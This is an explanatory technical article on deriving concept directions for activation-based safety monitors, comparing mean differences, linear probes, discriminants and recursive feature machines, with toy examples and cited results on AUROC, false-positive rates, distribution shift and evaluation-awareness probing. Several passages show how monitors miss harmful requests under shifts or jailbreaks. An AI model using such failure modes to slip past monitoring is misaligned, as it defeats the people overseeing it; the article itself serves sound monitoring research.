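# Gradient-derived and activation-derived concept directions for safety monitoring

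## Activations, directions and what it means for a model to use a feature

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which the user never sees. These contain much information about the text, including its language, its topic and often whether a request is harmful. An activation monitor is a small program that reads these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they match something the operator wants to catch, such as a deceptive answer or a request for help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind has put this approach into service. The practical reason for it, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), is that the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the monitor adds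 only its own arithmetic.

Many monitors of this kind use a concept direction, a single vector meant to represent one concept. Researchers compute these vectors either from statistics of the activations or from derivatives, of which there are two easily confused kinds.

### The residual stream

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector after any layer is a running sum:

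activation = starting vector of the token + everything the attention parts have added so far + everything the MLPs have added so far

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

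Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. It stays even if no later layer uses it.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream also need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may combine all the coordinates.

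### Concepts as directions

The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states it in this form: every feature has its own direction W and is present with some strength x, and the activation is the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ and so on. Only this sum is linear, and the model's computation of the strengths from the text can be arbitrarily complicated.

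A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis holds that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for deception and for fiction, each of length 1, have a dot product of 0.1. A short story with fiction at strength 20 and no deception then scores 2 for deception, as much as a mildly deceptive text would.

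It is unsettled how much of this is true of real models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since anyone can say that a feature that fails the test is not one of those the hypothesis covers. They propose stating each claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one distribution of data. "The deception direction" is therefore best read as shorthand for a direction at one layer of one model, for deception as one dataset defines it.

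### A monitor as a dot product

The monitor scores an activation h against a direction w by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. With h = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.5, 0, 1), the score is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. The operator sets a threshold, say 3.5, and a score above it triggers an alarm, such as a refusal, a pause or a human review. A prompt of many tokens yields many scores, which the monitor has to combine, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

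The score measures only how far the activation h extends along w. Adding a vector perpendicular to w, however large, doesn't change the score. The choice of w therefore determines which changes in h affect the score.

### What a gradient is

The function f(x, y) = xy equals 6 at the point x = 3, y = 2. Increasing x by 0.01 raises the value to 6.02, and increasing y by 0.01 instead raises it to 6.03. So at that point f rises at a rate of 2 per unit of x and 3 per unit of y. The vector of these rates, (2, 3), is the gradient of f at that point, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest.

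A gradient describes how a function changes near one point, so estimates based on it can be wrong for larger steps. If both variables rise by 1, the gradient gives an estimate of 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, while the true value is 4 × 3 = 12. The gradient can also differ between points. At x = 3, y = 0 it is (0, 3), and changing x alone has no effect, although x matters as soon as y is not zero. The gradient of a linear function, however, is the same everywhere and consists of the function's coefficients. For 5x + 2y, it is (5, 2). If a function has several outputs, their gradients can be stacked as rows to form a matrix called the Jacobian.

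Here we differentiate with respect to the coordinates of an activation and hold the model's weights fixed, whereas training differentiates with respect to the weights.

### Three sources of a direction

To compute an activation-derived direction, a researcher records a model's activations at one layer on texts with and without the concept, then either subtracts one average from the other or fits a linear probe, a small classifier whose weights serve as the direction. The direction reflects how activations differ between the two sets of texts, including differences that are only correlated with the concept. The calculation does not use the model's later layers, so the direction does not measure how those layers use the activations.

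To find a classifier-gradient direction, the researcher fits a classifier, usually a nonlinear one, to the activations and then differentiates it. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) averages the gradients into a matrix, called the average gradient outer product (AGOP), and takes its leading eigenvectors. These are the directions along which the predicted label changes most, and they can capture patterns that are not linearly separable. But the classifier is separate from the model, so its gradient, too, would be the same if every later layer were deleted. If the classifier is linear, its gradient is a multiple of its weights, and the method reduces to an ordinary probe.

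A model-gradient direction comes from differentiating the model itself. The researcher picks an output, such as the logit of a word that opens a refusal, and computes its derivative with respect to the activation at an earlier layer, through all the layers in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this method with the Jacobian lens, which averages such derivatives over many texts to give one direction per vocabulary token. These directions show which changes to an activation would affect the output, but not how activations vary in practice, so pushing an activation along one may have a powerful effect even if activations hardly vary along it on real text. Like any gradient, they describe only the effect of small changes, around the texts on which the researcher computed them, on the output the researcher chose.

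The word "gradient" can refer to either of two derivatives, which measure unrelated things. One is the derivative of a fitted classifier, which shows what predicts the label, and the other is the derivative of the model's output, which shows what changes that output.

### Decodable, steerable, used

A concept is decodable at a layer if some simple function of the activations predicts it on new examples. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader", meaning that it describes what an outside observer can extract.

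A direction is steerable if adding a multiple of it to the activation changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Testing this requires intervening on the model, so it provides causal evidence, which decoding does not.

A model uses a direction if the natural variation along it on ordinary inputs affects the model's behaviour. Authors often treat this as the same thing as steerability. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, defines steerability as "whether the model uses this signal for decision-making". But steering can push the activation to values it never reaches on its own, and the model's behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally operates. Lee and colleagues distinguish "representation formation" from "representation use", and test for use by checking whether a specified intervention produces the matching change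 in behaviour. The result of that test depends heavily on the choice of intervention. Swapping in a value from another real text tests use more directly than adding a large artificial shift.

A toy model illustrates the difference between the three. Its activation has three coordinates, a, b and c, and it refuses a request whenever y = a + 5c is above zero. An early layer sets both a and b to +1 for harmful requests and to −1 for harmless ones. No later layer takes b as input. The coordinate c is 0 on all ordinary text.

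A probe on b identifies harmful requests perfectly, but raising, lowering or erasing b never changes an answer. Harmfulness is therefore decodable from b, even though the model does not use b. Nothing can be decoded from c, because it is always zero, but raising it by 1 makes the model refuse everything, so c is steerable although the model does not ordinarily use it. Only a is decodable, steerable and used by the model.

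The methods return different vectors here. The average is (1, 1, 0) for harmful requests and (−1, −1, 0) for harmless ones, so the mean difference is (2, 2, 0), and half of it lies on b, which has no effect. Because a and b always agree, a typical classifier fit splits its weight between them, and its gradient points the same way as the mean difference. The gradient of y is (1, 0, 5), and most of it lies on a coordinate that never varies. Steering along (2, 2, 0) would still work because part of the push lands on a, so successful steering does not show that the model uses the whole direction.

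The obvious test of whether a model uses a direction, erasing it and checking whether behaviour changes, can also mislead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the model may still use the information even if its behaviour doesn't change, because it may hold a second copy. For example, if the toy model computed y from the larger of a and b, erasing b alone would change no decision, even though the model reads b. Information can also influence behaviour without being decodable, so *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) recommends asking both what information is present and what is used.

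### Measuring a monitor

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

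An operator has to choose a threshold to run a monitor, but AUROC is calculated without choosing one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm at the chosen threshold. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful case at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 950 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, but at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 5%, the monitor catches no harmful prompts. False alarms are a bigger problem when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% means about a hundred false alarms for each harmful request. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-positive rate per check grows to about 40%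 over ten independent checks of the same harmless task, and to 64% over twenty.

All these figures describe the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it is applied to. Kramár and colleagues study a simple case, in which probes trained on short prompts are applied to long ones. A shift can make the ranking of cases less accurate, or it can preserve the ranking but move all the scores, so that the old threshold no longer gives the expected false-positive rate.

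The toy model shows why the source of a direction matters. Suppose harmful requests arrive in a new language, for which the early layer still sets a to +1 but sets b to −3. The model refuses them as before, but the mean-difference score is 2 − 6 = −4, the same score harmless requests used to get, so the monitor doesn't flag them. Now suppose a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, leaves a and b at +1 but lowers c to −1. The mean-difference score is still 4, so the monitor flags the request. The model-gradient score is 1 − 5 = −4. Because this score matches the model's behaviour, and the model is about to comply, it gives no warning that the request is harmful.

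## Directions from activation statistics: mean differences and linear probes

An activation-derived direction is computed from one activation vector h per text and a label t, which is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers commonly use four formulas for this, which can give very different directions on the same data.

### Four formulas

The simplest is the mean difference, the average activation with the concept (μ₊) minus the average without it (μ₋):

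w = μ₊ − μ₋

Computing a mean difference requires no fitting and has no settings to tune. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used this method to look for a direction that separates tests from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In one of their datasets, two copies of a prompt ask the model whether it is undergoing an evaluation. One copy ends with "(A) Yes" and the other with "(B) No", and the researchers recorded the activation at the answer. They balanced how often A and B appeared across each dataset, because otherwise the direction might have captured the difference between the letters.

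Some datasets consist of matched pairs, such as a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. Subtracting within each pair gives a list of differences d₁, d₂ and so on, whose average is again the mean difference. Instead of averaging them, the researcher can take their top principal component, the direction along which they vary most:

v = the vector of length 1 that makes (v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + … as large as possible

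Because of the squares, v and −v fit equally well, so the researcher needs labelled examples to decide which one points towards more of the concept. Principal component analysis also normally begins by subtracting the average difference, which can remove the concept direction. Suppose the differences are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Without the subtraction, the top component is (1, 0), the same direction as the mean difference. Subtracting the average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the top component becomes (0, 1), perpendicular to the concept. Swapping the order within a random half of the pairs avoids this problem, because the average difference is then close to zero.

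The principal component captures only the largest source of variation, so if the programs in each pair differ more in length than in anything related to correctness, it captures length. The mean difference captures everything that differs on average, including correctness and any confounder that comes with it. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 576 configurations across four models and two coding benchmarks. The mean difference did better on both benchmarks, and the choice between the two methods was the only design choice whose preferred setting never reversed.

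Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, starts from a formula for the probability that a text has the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The fitting program searches for the w and b that make the labels in the data most likely. It typically works in steps, each adding to w a small multiple of the sum of (t − p)h over all the texts. If the two classes are the same size and w and b start at zero, every p is ½ and the first step points exactly along the mean difference. In later steps, texts that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently have t − p close to zero and barely change w, so the difficult texts increasingly determine its direction. The mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, so the probe can separate them better (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

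The linear discriminant corrects the mean difference for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies among texts with the same label and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no classifier separates them better than one based on this direction. A probe fitted by least squares gives the same direction, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

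Estimating Σ takes a lot of data because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for activations with 4,096 coordinates. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting, which moves the resulting direction towards the mean difference.

### Layer, token and pooling

A text yields a separate activation for each token at each layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction at each of 80 layers for each of six training datasets, 480 in all, and kept the best layer for each dataset. The two strongest directions came from layers 24 and 23, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82, while the weakest of the six reached 0.64. A random direction scored 0.52 and prompt length alone 0.58, so the stronger directions detect something beyond length. But the researchers chose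 the layers on the same data they used to calculate these AUROCs, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation data and measured how much a bad choice lowers accuracy. They fitted mean differences on pairs of a correct program and a copy with one planted bug. They then used these directions to pick the correct program out of four candidates on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Accuracy was 19.6% at the layer that best separated the planted bugs from the correct programs. It rose to 32.9% when they chose the layer on held-out BigCodeBench tasks, close to the 36.8% at the layer that was best in hindsight.

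The choice of token matters as much, and the best choice varies between benchmarks. The last token is a natural candidate because attention can carry information there from the whole text. The main alternative is to average the activations over all response tokens. On BigCodeBench, one mean-difference configuration reached 71–77% with the average and only 48–54% with the last token. On HumanEval, whose problems are shorter and more self-contained, the same configuration reached 65–75% with the last token and 50–64% with the average.

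The prompt around the text can affect how well a direction works. One set of directions came from prompts that told the model to consider how correct the code was. These directions, read at the last token, scored 63–69% on BigCodeBench when the test prompts contained the same instruction, but 37–55% when they didn't.

A monitor can score different activations from those used to build its direction. Nguyen and colleagues built their direction from answer tokens, but scored new prompts by averaging over every token. Averaging can hide a short signal. If 5 tokens out of 100 score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.5. Taking the maximum would give 10, but then any stray token can cause a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold by maximising the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. This gives equal weight to a one-point change in either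 rate, which suits a balanced test set better than a monitor for rare events.

### Why a probe's weights tilt away from the concept

In an example with two activation coordinates, the concept raises the first by 2 on average and doesn't change the second, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, such as the formality of the text. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

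The mean difference ignores the second coordinate. How well it separates the classes depends on the gap between their average scores relative to the spread (standard deviation) within each class. If the variation is Gaussian, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a gap of 2 and a spread of 1, this gives Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

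If the second coordinate instead has a weight of k, the gap remains 2, since the classes have the same average on that coordinate. But the variance of the score becomes 1 + 1.6k + k², which is smallest at k = −0.8. The variance is then 0.36, so the standard deviation falls to 0.6 and the AUROC rises to 0.99. The weights (1, −0.8) give the direction of the linear discriminant, which is about 39 degrees from the mean difference.

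In a two-dimensional example, activations average (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 0) with it. A formal text without the concept has the activation (1.5, 1.2), and an informal text with it has (1, −0.8). The mean difference uses only the first coordinate, so it wrongly ranks the formal text higher, at 1.5 against 1. The discriminant ranks them correctly, giving the formal text 1.5 − 0.96 = 0.54 and the informal text 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. Although the second coordinate contains no information about the concept, it indicates how much of the first is due to formality, and the discriminant's negative weight subtracts that part.

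The correction relies on the correlation staying the same. If it flips to −0.8 in deployment, subtracting the second coordinate adds noise instead of cancelling it. The variance of the discriminant's score rises to 2.92 and its AUROC drops to about 0.80, while the mean difference's AUROC stays at 0.92. With the threshold halfway between the two class averages, the discriminant's false-positive rate rises from about 5% to 28%, while the mean difference's stays at 16%. The mean difference is not robust in general, however, since a change that raised the first coordinate of harmless texts would cause false positives for both methods.

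### Filters and patterns

The distinction comes from neuroscience, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a signal arises. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that such maps can be badly wrong. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), although the second sensor contains none of the brain signal. In another example, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

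They call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single signal, one can be converted into the other:

pattern ∝ covariance of the data × filter

This covariance is computed over all the data, with both classes together. In the example above, if the classes are equally large, the gap between them adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, making it 2. Multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) by the filter (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which again points along the mean difference. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it before comparing brain regions, because the raw weights can be nonzero in places with no relevant signal.

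Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the argument to concept directions in neural networks. To find the pattern, they predict each coordinate of the activation from the label, whereas a probe predicts the label from all the coordinates. With a yes-or-no label, the best prediction of a coordinate for each class is the class average, so the pattern equals the mean difference.

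They tested this on image classifiers, where they could create a known concept. For example, they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions and compared the same image's activations with and without it to obtain the true direction. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier. The support vector machine's weights separated the classes better, as the theory predicts.

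In language models, the angle between a probe's weights and the mean difference can be large. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run without such reasoning. The cosine between the probe weights and the mean difference, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, or angles of more than 70 degrees. After the weights were converted into patterns, the cosine was 0.99. The algebra largely guarantees that agreement, so the low cosines before conversion are the informative result.

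A well-fitted filter is better for detecting a concept in data like the training data, because it cancels noise. The pattern is better for removing a concept, as Fel and colleagues prove for linear information. In the two-coordinate example, removing the component along the mean difference leaves no gap between the class averages, while removing the component along the discriminant leaves a gap of 1.25, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

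Fel and colleagues also describe a family of directions that runs from the filter to the pattern and beyond it. Each direction maximises

(squared correlation with the label) × (variance of the score)^γ

Setting γ = 0 gives the least-squares probe, and γ = 1 gives the mean difference. As γ increases further, the direction approaches the top principal component of the activations. In an experiment that used these directions to train a classifier of bird photographs to stop relying on the background, results improved steadily from the probe towards the mean difference. The experiment tested changing what a model relies on, so it doesn't show that the mean difference is better at detecting backgrounds.

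The same distinction between filters and patterns applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that reconstructs activations from a few active features. Its encoder acts as a filter by calculating how active each feature is, while its decoder acts as a pattern by writing the feature back into the activation. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder for detection and the decoder for specifying what to change.

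### Unstable weights

Most probes include a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, to keep them from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, which can change the weights far more than the accuracy. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this with a logistic probe for true and false statements in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They listed the 30 features with the largest weights under different penalties and compared the lists using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

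| Penalty | Overlap with the unpenalised probe | Features in common, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong | 0.07 | 4 |

Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 throughout, so high training accuracy doesn't determine which features "the probe relies on". These figures cover only the data used to fit the probes, and accuracy on new statements could be lower.

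Part of the explanation is that a penalty on the squared length of the weights moves a filter towards the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, such a penalty on a least-squares probe has the same effect as adding a constant to both variances before computing the discriminant:

| Constant added | Weights | Angle from mean difference | AUROC at correlation 0.8 | AUROC at correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
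| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| No limit (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A small penalty here reduces accuracy on familiar data only slightly and gives some protection if the correlation flips. Tuning on validation data with the old correlation would miss this compromise because it would select no penalty.

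Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite best solution when a probe can separate the training texts perfectly, because scaling up the weights that separate them always makes the labels more likely. Perfect separation is easy with thousands of coordinates. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that the direction of the weights still converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. That margin depends only on the texts closest to the boundary, so replacing a few of them can change the direction.

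Mehrafarin and Konstas found that probe weights varied more than the mean difference across subsets of the data. Probe weights from different subsets had cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference. Tiwari and colleagues avoided the logistic probe for their main analysis. They used a method from earlier work that predicts the activations from two labels, whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation, and takes only the part due to truth as the direction. This direction is a pattern that accounts for one confounder, negation, and the method has no penalty to tune.

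The units of the coordinates also affect both directions. Pahde and colleagues prove that if one coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger, its entry in the mean difference also grows 1,000-fold, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic probe shrinks 1,000-fold. This favours the mean difference for finding the concept's direction, since it follows the change in the activations. The probe is better for detection because its smaller weight cancels the larger coordinate and leaves its scores unchanged, whereas that coordinate's contribution to the mean-difference score grows a million-fold and can outweigh all the others. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance beforehand prevents this.

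Two probes can have very different weights and still score the training texts almost identically if the weights differ only along directions in which the activations of those texts hardly vary. Their scores diverge on new texts whose activations do vary along those directions, and the training data do not indicate which probe will be right on those texts.

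## Gradients of a classifier fitted to activations: recursive feature machines

Mean differences and linear probes can miss a concept that affects activations nonlinearly. Suppose one coordinate is +2 on half of the texts with the concept, −2 on the other half, and 0 on texts without it. Both classes average 0, so the mean difference is 0, and no linear score based on that coordinate has an AUROC above 0.5. A nonlinear classifier can learn that both +2 and −2 indicate the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues use a nonlinear classifier called a recursive feature machine (RFM) and compute concept directions from its derivatives.

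### The algorithm

An RFM begins with kernel ridge regression, which predicts a text's label from labelled texts with similar activations. The Laplace kernel measures the similarity of two activations x and z:

K(x, z) = e^(−distance(x, z) / L)

Identical activations have a similarity of 1. If L, the bandwidth, is 1, the similarity falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.05 at a distance of 3. The prediction for an activation h is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training activations:

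f(h) = α₁K(h, x₁) + α₂K(h, x₂) + … + αₙK(h, xₙ)

The weights α solve n linear equations, one for each training text, which require the prediction for that text to match its label. The "ridge" is a constant that relaxes this requirement slightly, so that the predictor fits less of the noise in the training data. The labels can take values other than 0 and 1. For example, Beaglehole and colleagues also fitted RFMs to product reviews rated from 1 to 5.

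Ordinary distance treats every direction in activation space alike, although most of them have little to do with any one concept. To find out which directions matter, the algorithm computes the gradient g of f at each training activation and averages the outer products:

M = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ) / n

This matrix, M, is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For a gradient (p, q), the outer product has rows (p², pq) and (pq, q²). For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v, so it is large when small changes to the activation along v change the prediction a lot.

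The squares prevent slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. In the opening example, the prediction falls as the coordinate rises from −2 to 0, then rises as the coordinate continues to +2. If the slopes are −0.5 on one side and +0.5 on the other, the average slope is zero, but the average squared slope is 0.25.

The algorithm then uses M to redefine distance:

distance(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

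Differences along sensitive directions now count more in the distance between activations. Suppose the label depends only on the first of two coordinates. A training text with the concept has activation (1, 0), and one without it has activation (−1, 3). A new text at (0.5, 3) is 3.04 away from the first and 1.5 away from the second, so the prediction wrongly leans towards the concept being absent. If M gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01, the distances become 0.58 and 1.5, and the prediction leans towards the concept being present.

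The algorithm then refits the predictor with the new distances, recomputes M and repeats. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. Beaglehole and colleagues usually ran eight rounds at each layer and chose the bandwidth and the ridge on held-out texts. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the group's February 2026 study in *Science* covered 512 concepts, and that finding and steering one took under a minute on a single graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples.

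### From the matrix to directions

The concept directions are the top eigenvectors of M. The first is the direction in which the classifier's average squared slope is largest, the second is the direction perpendicular to the first in which it is largest, and so on. As with principal components, the sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so it is chosen using the labels.

Several eigenvectors can together represent a concept with several parts, but each eigenvector need not match one part. Suppose "harmful" covers malware and weapons, and the gradient is (1, 0) at half the training texts and (0.6, 0.8) at the other half. M then has the rows (0.68, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32). Its top eigenvector lies along (2, 1), halfway between the two gradients, and the other lies along (1, −2). Neither eigenvector matches the malware or weapons direction, although together they span the plane containing both.

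Finding the right direction may not be enough for detection either. In the opening example, the AGOP identifies the correct coordinate, but a dot product with it still gives −2 or +2 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, so the AUROC remains 0.5. A monitor needs a second nonlinear step to flag both extremes.

### Combining layers

Beaglehole and colleagues fit a separate RFM at every layer, using the activation at the last token. They score each text along the resulting directions and pass all the scores to a final classifier, which is either a linear regression or another RFM. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, two directions per layer give 64 scores per text. They fit the final classifier on validation texts that the layer RFMs have not seen, because an RFM that has overfitted its training texts would look more reliable on those texts than it is.

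If the final classifier is linear, the whole monitor is too:

score = a₁(w₁·h₁) + a₂(w₂·h₂) + … + b

Here h₁ is the activation at the first layer, w₁ is the direction there and a₁ is the weight of that layer's score. The nonlinear fit affects only the choice of directions, so running the monitor takes only dot products. An RFM as the final classifier takes more computation but can respond to both extremes of a score, or to combinations of scores from different layers.

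*Beyond Linear Probes* uses another nonlinear classifier as a monitor, a polynomial that extends the linear probe. The monitor can evaluate the polynomial's terms one at a time, so it uses more computation only on difficult inputs. The AGOP is defined for any differentiable predictor, so it would also yield directions from a polynomial.

### What this gradient measures

The function f is the researcher's classifier, and the AGOP describes its sensitivity. For a linear probe, f(h) = w·h + b, the gradient is w at every text. The AGOP is therefore wwᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies along w. For a logistic probe, the gradient is

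p(1 − p)w

where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for texts that the probe classifies confidently, so the gradient's length varies, but it always points along w. The AGOP is again a multiple of wwᵀ. With w = (1, −0.8), for instance, wwᵀ has the rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.64), and multiplying it by w gives (1.64, −1.312), which is 1.64 times w. Differentiating a linear probe thus returns the direction that the researcher already had.

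A nonlinear classifier doesn't always give a new direction either. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the true probability of the concept is a logistic function of w·h, where w is the linear discriminant. Given enough data, an RFM's predictions would approach this function, and the top eigenvector of its AGOP would approach the discriminant. The AGOP direction is a filter, like a probe's weights, and can depend on the same noise correlations. It can improve on the discriminant only when the classes don't fit this Gaussian model, for example because the concept covers several separate clusters of texts.

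The formula for f also limits which directions an RFM can find. Each training activation xᵢ adds a multiple of M(xᵢ − h) to the gradient at h. In the first round M is the identity matrix, so the gradient at a training text is a weighted sum of differences between training activations. Later rounds stay in the span of these differences because M is built from earlier gradients. An RFM can therefore return only directions along which the training activations vary. In the first section's toy model, it could not find the coordinate c, which is always zero on ordinary text, but it would give the unused coordinate b as much weight as a.

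The calculation needs only a table of numbers and a label for each row. *CAPYBARA* applies the same algorithm to antibody measurements to find which virus variants best predict the response to another variant. The AGOP ranks the inputs by how much they affect the prediction, even though no language model is involved. When the rows are a language model's activations, the AGOP ranks directions by how much they affect the classifier's prediction. This calculation doesn't use the model's later layers. Their effect appears only in the derivatives of the model's own output, which the next section covers.

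AGOP directions can still change a model's behaviour. Beaglehole and colleagues added the top eigenvector at each layer to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which made the models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. A judge model rated these translations higher than those produced with four other kinds of direction. All five kinds did about equally well at steering Llama to translate English sentences into Mandarin, German and Spanish, with average ratings between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 4.

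They call it an open question why this works. English and Chinese use different characters, so many directions could tell them apart, and there is no obvious reason why adding one of these directions should produce a translation. They illustrate the problem with two long, parallel clusters of points, where the direction that best separates the clusters is very different from the shift that would move one onto the other.

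### Detection when training and test data match

Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFMs with linear and logistic regression on several datasets. HaluEval's question-answering part pairs questions with correct or invented answers. FAVA contains passages that may include hallucinations (invented or false content). HaluEval-Wild contains user queries that tend to cause hallucinations, and the classifier must sort the queries into six categories. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, using the figures first published in 2025.

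| Method | HaluEval question answering | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| RFM, layers combined by RFM | 93.8 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression, layers combined by linear regression | 92.9 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Logistic regression, layers combined by logistic regression | 93.5 | 61.4 | 66.7 |

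On HaluEval question answering, logistic regression does better than the RFM at a single layer, but the RFM leads by 0.3 percentage points after combining layers. Combining layers improves the RFM by 2.2 points and logistic regression by 0.7, but on HaluEval-Wild it lowers the RFM's accuracy by almost 6 points. The results for FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are much noisier, with reported uncertainties of about 3 to 9 points, because each test split contained only 100 texts for FAVA and 50 for HaluEval-Wild.

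The ranking changes with the model too. On Gemma-2-9B, combined logistic regression beats the combined RFM on HaluEval question answering, by 92.4% to 91.9%. On FAVA, the combined RFM reaches 66.4%, compared with 60.5% for the best linear or logistic method. The paper also tests distribution shift by applying directions from question answering to other kinds of hallucination.

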